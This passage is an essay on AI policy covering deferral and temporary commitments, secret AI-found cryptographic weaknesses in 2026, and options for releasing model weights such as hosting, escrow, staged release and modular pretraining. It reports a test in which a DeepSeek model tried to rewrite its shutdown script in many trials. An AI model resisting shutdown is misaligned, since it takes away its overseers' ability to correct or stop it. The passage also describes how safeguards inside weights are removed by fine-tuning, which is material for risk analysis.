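A commitment is explicitly temporary if it states from the start when it will end or when people must decide again. Berg's group called for a meeting in the same letter that asked for the pause, so everyone knew when they would reconsider it. Google's security researchers normally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. The deadline protects users from a company that would rather never fix the flaw. People who disagree about the long run may still agree on a temporary rule, because neither side gives up its position permanently. But the balance of power can shift before the rule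 ends. For example, a twenty-year treaty on who may train the strongest models could make its beneficiaries powerful enough to dictate what replaces it.

A fixed date for deciding again also helps with the objection that deferral never ends. Every generation can say that the next will know more, and if they all defer for this reason, nobody ever decides. The philosopher John Pollock illustrated the problem in 1983 with a wine that improves every day forever. An immortal owner always has a reason to wait another day, and so never drinks it.

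Few real decisions resemble the wine, because people learn less from each additional year while waiting continues to do harm. Suppose a mistaken release would cause 20 units of expected harm, each year of study halves it, and each year of waiting causes 4 units of harm. The first year of study reduces the expected harm by 10 and the second by 5, so both are worthwhile. The third would reduce it by only 2.5, so the developer should decide after two years. The objection is more serious when each generation expects a great discovery soon, or when the people harmed by the delay are not the ones who choose it.

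Waiting is also a decision. Whoever waits leaves people without a model in the meantime and chooses who will decide next. A company that says it is leaving the matter to future generations is in practice leaving it to its next board, which may be small and answer only to shareholders.

In the interview with Patel, MacAskill suggested a way to hold people accountable for decisions they make on behalf of the future. A country could choose an assembly by lot, and thirty years later a panel would assess its decisions and set its members' pensions accordingly. After another thirty years, a second panel would assess the first. MacAskill was sceptical that this would work, though he wanted some country to try it. It seems particularly unsuited to AI models, which go out of date long before the first panel would meet. A yearly review by people who took no part in the original decision would suit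 them better.

### Restraint that cannot last

A developer that keeps its weights private still cannot guarantee that later generations will be able to choose a world where only a few people have the capability, because other developers may spread it.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), explains why this choice is hard to keep. A government that wants to control the strongest models at any given time can focus on the few companies with enough computers to train them, but controlling a fixed ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, means watching more people every year as that ability needs less computing power. Toner writes that a laptop with a good gaming chip can often do what needed a world-class computing cluster only a couple of years before. She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon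 takes less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Uranium has not become easier to use in this way, yet the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that enforcing controls on it has still taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

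Toner therefore proposes to treat the gap between the leading models and the ones everyone can get as an "adaptation buffer", which gives people time to build defences against capabilities they expect to spread anyway. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had also urged more attention to adaptation, as a complement to restrictions on what AI systems can do. Toner's examples include helping power grid operators improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. Many such measures don't involve AI, so they would work even if defenders had no better models than attackers.

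Developers can lengthen the adaptation period by delaying wide access to a capability, and researchers can lengthen it by predicting the capability earlier, so that preparations begin before any model has it. If open models trail closed ones by six months, and testers can predict a capability a year before closed models have it, defenders get eighteen months to prepare instead of six. In 2025, Toner thought the adaptation period for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun, because the tests gave a clear enough warning.

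Restraint that is bound to fail can therefore still be worthwhile if people use the time to prepare. A two-month delay in which hospitals repair their systems is more useful than a two-year delay in which they do nothing. The adaptation period may still be too short. Toner warns that several dangers could arrive at once, or that somebody could find a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking. She also limits the argument to misuse by people. Societies have long experience of adapting to new weapons and tools, but they have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than humans.

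### The secret weaknesses of 2026

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. A large quantum computer could solve some of these problems, so NIST, the American standards agency, has adopted "post-quantum" algorithms that rely on different problems. Several of these involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In late 2026, AI companies reported discoveries about both the new and old algorithms, and disclosed them very differently.

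Anthropic published its results on lattices on 30 November, after sharing them with outside cryptographers and the American government. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the company, the results had no practical consequences for today's security but lowered long-term confidence in some kinds of lattice. Outside cryptographers found the work interesting but no threat to anything in use, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). Since nobody could use the results for an attack, withholding them would have achieved little.

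The discoveries about older cryptography are still secret. On 2 December the NSA, the American agency for electronic spying and code-breaking, and two other government offices announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. The offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but wanted systems ready for the "inevitable widespread use" of such AI, including by criminals. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that a British official confirmed a new and valid discovery on 3 December, unrelated to the lattice work. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing the methods.

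This secrecy is unlikely to last many years. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so others presumably can too, and they now know from the announcements that there is something to find. Soghoian recounts that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptographic library, tried to infer the vulnerable algorithm from the NSA's guidance. His guess, a widely used family of elliptic curves, is unconfirmed. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA does not say in the guidance that anyone has weakened the algorithms it tells operators to remove.

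The secrecy is more useful as time to adapt, because the weaknesses are in the mathematics and can be fully fixed only by replacing the algorithms. An American order from June set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important government systems and 2035 for the rest. Open models have recently followed closed ones within three to eight months. If rivals find these weaknesses nearly as quickly, they will have them years before the deadlines. The comparison is rough, because making a particular mathematical discovery also requires luck and a decision to look for it. But Anthropic and OpenAI evidently do not expect to have until 2030, since they now plan to move their own systems by mid-2027 instead of several years from now. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), six other large technology companies joined them in supporting a faster switch.

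A system that switches before attackers have the method is safe from it afterwards, so the delay can protect future communications completely. It does much less for messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now in order to read it later. The mathematician Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this problem. If data must stay secret for x years, the switch takes y years, and attackers get a working method in z years, some secrets will be exposed whenever

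x + y > z.

Suppose medical records must stay private for 20 years, the switch takes four years, and attackers have the method in three. During the fourth year, attackers can read new records as they are sent, as well as any they copied over the previous 20 years. If defenders finish the switch in one year, records sent after that are safe, but copies made earlier are not. Keeping the method secret for one more year protects only the copies whose 20 years run out during that year.

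Waiting also does not fix equipment that accepts only one algorithm. Many devices check a digital signature before installing an update, to confirm that it comes from the manufacturer. If the check is built into a chip, the owner may have to replace the hardware to change the algorithm. The NSA therefore wants buyers to demand the new algorithms before they purchase anything. NIST uses the term "crypto agility" for the ability to replace an algorithm while keeping a system secure and running. Someone who buys an agile system leaves the next choice of algorithm to successors who will know which ones have failed. The lattice results are a reason to expect that those successors may need to switch.

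Secrecy also has drawbacks. NIST did not name any algorithms in its statement of 3 December, and Soghoian complains that outsiders have only rumours to work from. People who don't know which systems are in danger can't decide which to fix first, and he fears that a panicked migration will cost more and take important systems offline. The government could name the affected algorithms without publishing the methods. That would help defenders set priorities, but it would also narrow the search for anyone trying to rediscover the attack.

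Very few people are making these choices. Anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, and that the agency was considering requiring a first look at significant findings (The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*). *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency has pushed back on reports of a requested pause and says it isn't slowing AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the government is right to decide who sees such work. But the NSA breaks other people's codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could have reasons to keep a weakness secret for longer than public safety requires. Soghoian would rather have NIST speak for the government, and have outside cryptographers briefed and free to talk.

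Pausing the research is also harder to defend than withholding a result. When a company keeps a method secret, some defenders know about it and can press for the switch. If defenders stop the research, they learn nothing while their adversaries continue. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for a similar argument. Both companies have an interest in continuing their research, but the argument does not depend on that interest, since a pause by three American companies would not bind anyone else.

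The companies have given no date for publishing the methods. They and the government could commit to publishing them once the most important systems have been replaced, and have independent cryptographers review any extension of the secrecy. Otherwise the secrecy may end only when someone else publishes the attack or uses it.

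## Forms of release that keep later choices open

A developer that is unsure whether to publish a model's weights can let people use the model in other ways and decide later. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

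### Hosted access and vetted users

A developer that hosts a model keeps control of it while the service runs, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, and can still publish the weights later. If the developer closes or loses interest, later generations may lose both the service and the chance to publish the weights.

Hosting a model stops protecting the public if someone steals its weights or a rival copies its abilities through distillation. A company can also weaken the protection by publishing the weights of a smaller model with a similar design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

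Some companies let customers retrain a model on their own data while the weights stay on the company's machines. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines argues that its service of this kind, Tinker, gives customers most of the benefits of openness and still lets the provider watch for misuse and revoke access. The company sells Tinker, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it concedes that retraining makes more serious misuse possible than ordinary hosting does.

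A developer can also limit access to people it has vetted. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a proposal from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, would let credentialed researchers download some models that are too dangerous to publish, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data. Other researchers would work in a "sandbox", where they could experiment with a model without having a copy of its weights.

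A developer can close a sandbox at any time, but it can take back downloaded weights only if every recipient deletes them. A single leak makes the release permanent. If each of 100 recipients independently has a 1 per cent chance per year of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak within a year is 63 per cent. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked a week after Meta began offering it to approved researchers.

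### Staged and delayed release

In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step. Thinking Machines would first let defenders use a model to find and repair weaknesses, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Vetted defenders could then retrain it to build protective tools, and vetted safety researchers could examine its weights. Next, the public would get monitored access. The company might then publish the weights, but it stresses that a staged release need not end with publication.

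The developer can go back at any stage before the weights leave its control, but it may keep going because it has announced a schedule or because competitors are moving ahead. Clear rules for stopping would help, but Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence should justify the next stage or what should halt the process.

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. According to Axios, the company had deliberately trained the model in controlled environments to find software weaknesses. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai restricted the most sensitive features to vetted security partners and published a record of 2,436 weaknesses in 269 open-source projects. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, knew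 of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights. OpenAI had given the same reason for delaying its open-weight model in 2025.

Z.ai then published the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of cyberattacks. Two weeks may be enough to test a model, but the maintainers of 269 projects could hardly have repaired thousands of weaknesses in that time, given how slowly maintainers repaired the flaws that Anthropic reported. A delay keeps the decision open only if the developer is willing to release the weights later than planned. The stronger safeguards did not help much either, since Anthropic's researchers later got past them most of the time in simulated tests.

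### Escrow and locked weights

In an escrow arrangement, the developer would deposit the weights with a trustee, along with conditions for releasing them. Software companies already do this with source code, so that customers can get it if the supplier goes bankrupt. The trustee might publish the weights after five years unless a regulator objected, or publish them only if an independent panel agreed. Until then, later people could still choose to release or withhold the weights, even if the developer had gone out of business or had come to prefer secrecy.

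If a developer deposits a model with a trustee who has the power to release it later, the arrangement fails if the trustee is careless or dishonest, or if the conditions for release are badly written. A thief could also copy the file. The most likely disappointment is that the model would be obsolete by the time anyone published it, though researchers might still want to study it. They would learn more if the developer had also deposited the training data and code.

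A developer could publish the weights in encrypted form and release the key later. It could divide the key so that, for example, any three of five institutions could unlock the model together. But nobody can take the key back once it is public. AI companies also found weaknesses in older cryptography in 2026, which is a reason not to trust one algorithm for decades, so keeping the encrypted file offline with a trustee is safer than publishing it.

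Other methods would let people use a model without seeing all its weights. With homomorphic encryption, a computer calculates on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Casper and colleagues report that current systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. A developer could also publish most of a model and keep a few layers on a server. Attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden parts of small models, and researchers do not yet know how much harder this is for large ones.

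### DeepSeek's policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its rules for releasing models. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company still intends to publish weights, but it approves hosting and publication separately, so a model may qualify for one and not the other. Before publishing weights, it takes these steps:

1. It tests the model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. It removes the filters that surround the hosted service, because people who download the weights will not have them.
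2. In each risk area, it compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models.
3. It assigns the model a tier in each area. L1 means weaker than the strongest open model. L2 means at least as strong as that model but behind the leading closed ones, and L3 means level with the closed models or ahead of them.
4. It can publish an L1 model after a standard safety assessment. For an L2 model, it must also examine how close the model comes to the company's "red lines", the outcomes it considers unacceptable. It must then reduce the risks, consider a phased release, and get its ethics committee's approval. It can publish an L3 model only if it also documents a sufficient margin of safety below the red lines.

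TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek does not base a model's tier on its overall benchmark ranking. This is sensible, because a model that is mediocre on average may be unusually good at hacking. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek may pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

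Testing without filters can change the results greatly. About a week before DeepSeek published its policy, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40 per cent of trials without the provider's filters and 12 per cent with them.

DeepSeek still judges its own models. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* says that the committee will have at least seven members from the company's management, security, legal, product and other teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. The company promises to keep its testing and release teams independent of each other, and to explain in each model's documentation why it published the model. But it relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin.

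Such a margin is hard to establish anyway. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) also doubts that companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with profit.

### When rivals raise the baseline

A model's tier under DeepSeek's policy can fall even if the model stays the same. Suppose DeepSeek has a model that scores 80 on a hacking test, when the best closed model scores 78 and the best open one 65. That puts it in L3. Six months later a closed model scores 87, which moves DeepSeek's model to L2. Then a rival publishes an open model that scores 82, and DeepSeek's drops to L1. If any model that scores above 75 is seriously dangerous, DeepSeek's was seriously dangerous in all three tiers.

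Relaxing the rules in this way is reasonable, because withholding a model does little to protect people once an equivalent is public. The red lines stay fixed whatever competitors release, so they can still stop an L2 or L3 model. But an L1 model needs no red-line analysis, so one reckless release by a rival lets DeepSeek skip that analysis for an equivalent model. The policy can therefore stop DeepSeek from being the first to publish a dangerous capability, but it does little to stop DeepSeek from publishing one that a rival has already released.

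Small increases in risk also add up, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. If every release adds 2 per cent to the existing risk, 35 releases double it.

Zhang recounts that before OpenAI published its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss-120b could add new biological capabilities to those already available, and published it.

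Thinking Machines also compared its Inkling models mainly with existing open models. Four outside organisations tested Inkling, and the company trained special versions to comply with harmful requests. These tests revealed no material increase in danger, so the company published the weights. It said that being less dangerous than the most dangerous open models is not enough, and it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. Even so, a later developer can now include Inkling among the existing models it uses for comparison.

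A company could limit this drift by also comparing each new model with what was public on a fixed date, and refusing to publish any model that exceeded that baseline by more than a set amount. This would hold back a capability for long only if the company's rivals accepted the same limit or a government imposed it.

### Safeguards inside the weights

Since users can remove any filter around a published model, some researchers try to make the weights themselves safer. One way is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues find that this works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and less well for general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. In a 2025 experiment, O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text about biological threats. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power that training required, but it also removed many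 harmless documents. Their model resisted thousands of steps of further training. OpenAI's attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective.

An attacker with suitable data may need only minutes and tens of dollars to run thousands of training steps. O'Brien and colleagues' model could also answer questions about biological threats when they gave it a text containing the answers. Filtering may be least useful against hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

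Developers can also train a finished model to resist tampering. Designers of these methods often report that their defences withstand thousands of harmful examples, but even the best fail after several hundred steps when other teams attack the models. Tse and colleagues note that training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone leading methods for making it "unlearn" a subject. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) addresses the related problem of preparing a model before release to resist learning a forbidden skill later.

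Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add small removable modules to a model's main network, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, for example, the virology module always learns from them, while the main network learns from them only some of the time. Removing the module afterwards takes away much of what the model learned about virology. A developer could therefore publish the main network, keep the virology module on its own servers for approved laboratories, and decide later whether to publish it.

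The removal is incomplete. In a test with children's stories, a model with the module for one topic removed still did as well on that topic as an ordinary model that had completed 61 per cent of its training, presumably because other stories had taught it much of what it needed. Filtering out all stories on the topic before training gave about the same result, 65 per cent. The researchers also trained an 800-million-weight model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language, and again came close to the results of filtering.

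Roland and colleagues found that the separation improved as they increased model size from 50 million to 5 billion weights, but K3 is 560 times larger than their largest model. They tried to recover the missing ability with only about half a million tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly the length of four novels, and expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power could recover part of it. Two of the eleven researchers work at Anthropic, whose chief executive called the method promising in July 2026.

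All these safeguards have to last as long as somebody keeps the file. If removing one costs $1 million today and the cost halves every year, it would cost less than $1,000 after ten years. A single well-funded team could also remove the safeguard sooner and publish the result, and then nobody else would have to pay. Developers should therefore judge a safeguard by how well it would hold up against the most capable person willing to share the result, and assume that this person's tools will improve.

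### Two frameworks for choosing

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones in the framework they wrote for Concordia AI and Z.ai, published in November 2026. A developer may publish a green model in full, should limit or stage access to a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. The zone depends on what the model could do after skilled people modified it, who could get it, where they might use it, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model can therefore move from red to yellow once laboratories screen orders for synthetic DNA, which gives a developer a reason to keep the weights and reassess the model later.

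In the Centre for Future Generations' July 2025 proposal, Özcan and colleagues also want access to widen as developers demonstrate safety. But they want government AI safety institutes, advised by specialists in fields such as biology, to lead the work on thresholds and tests. They worry that one company can publish what another considers too dangerous. That spring, Anthropic had warned that its closed Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make biological and other weapons, while DeepSeek's downloadable R1 scored higher on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may never be safe enough to publish.

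Common thresholds are the better answer to a rising baseline, because a rival's release would not relax them. But the institutes have different priorities and may not agree on thresholds in time. A developer can use Tse and colleagues' framework immediately, although it would be judging itself. Z.ai helped write the framework, which may explain why GLM-5.3 appears there as a good example. The framework also leaves loss of control out of its list of risks, on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows open release makes it worse. Concordia AI's own shutdown test is some evidence that open release might do so.

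Governments may set the tiers themselves. Cheung and Wang think Beijing is moving towards a system in which developers release basic models freely, submit leading ones to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones for use within China. This system would bind every Chinese developer, but people elsewhere would have no say in how Beijing defined the tiers.

The table sets each arrangement against four choices that later people might want.

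| Arrangement | Withdraw the model | Repair every copy | Publish the weights later | Use it without the developer's permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full secrecy | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone keeps the file | No |
| Hosted access | Yes, while the developer controls the only copies | Yes | Yes, if the developer is still willing | No |
| Sandbox for vetted users | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the developer is still willing | No |
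| Downloads for vetted users | Only if every recipient cooperates | Only if every recipient cooperates | Yes | Recipients only, within their agreements |
| Staged release | Until the weights leave the developer's control | Until then | Yes, at any stage | Only after publication |
| Weights published after a delay | Until publication | Until publication | Yes, or the developer can cancel | Only after publication |
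| Escrow | Until the trustee publishes | Until then, if someone can still do the work | Yes, even if the developer has closed | Only after publication |
| Weights published without a sensitive module | The module only | The module only | Yes, for the module | Yes, except for the module |
| Full publication | No | No | Already done | Yes |
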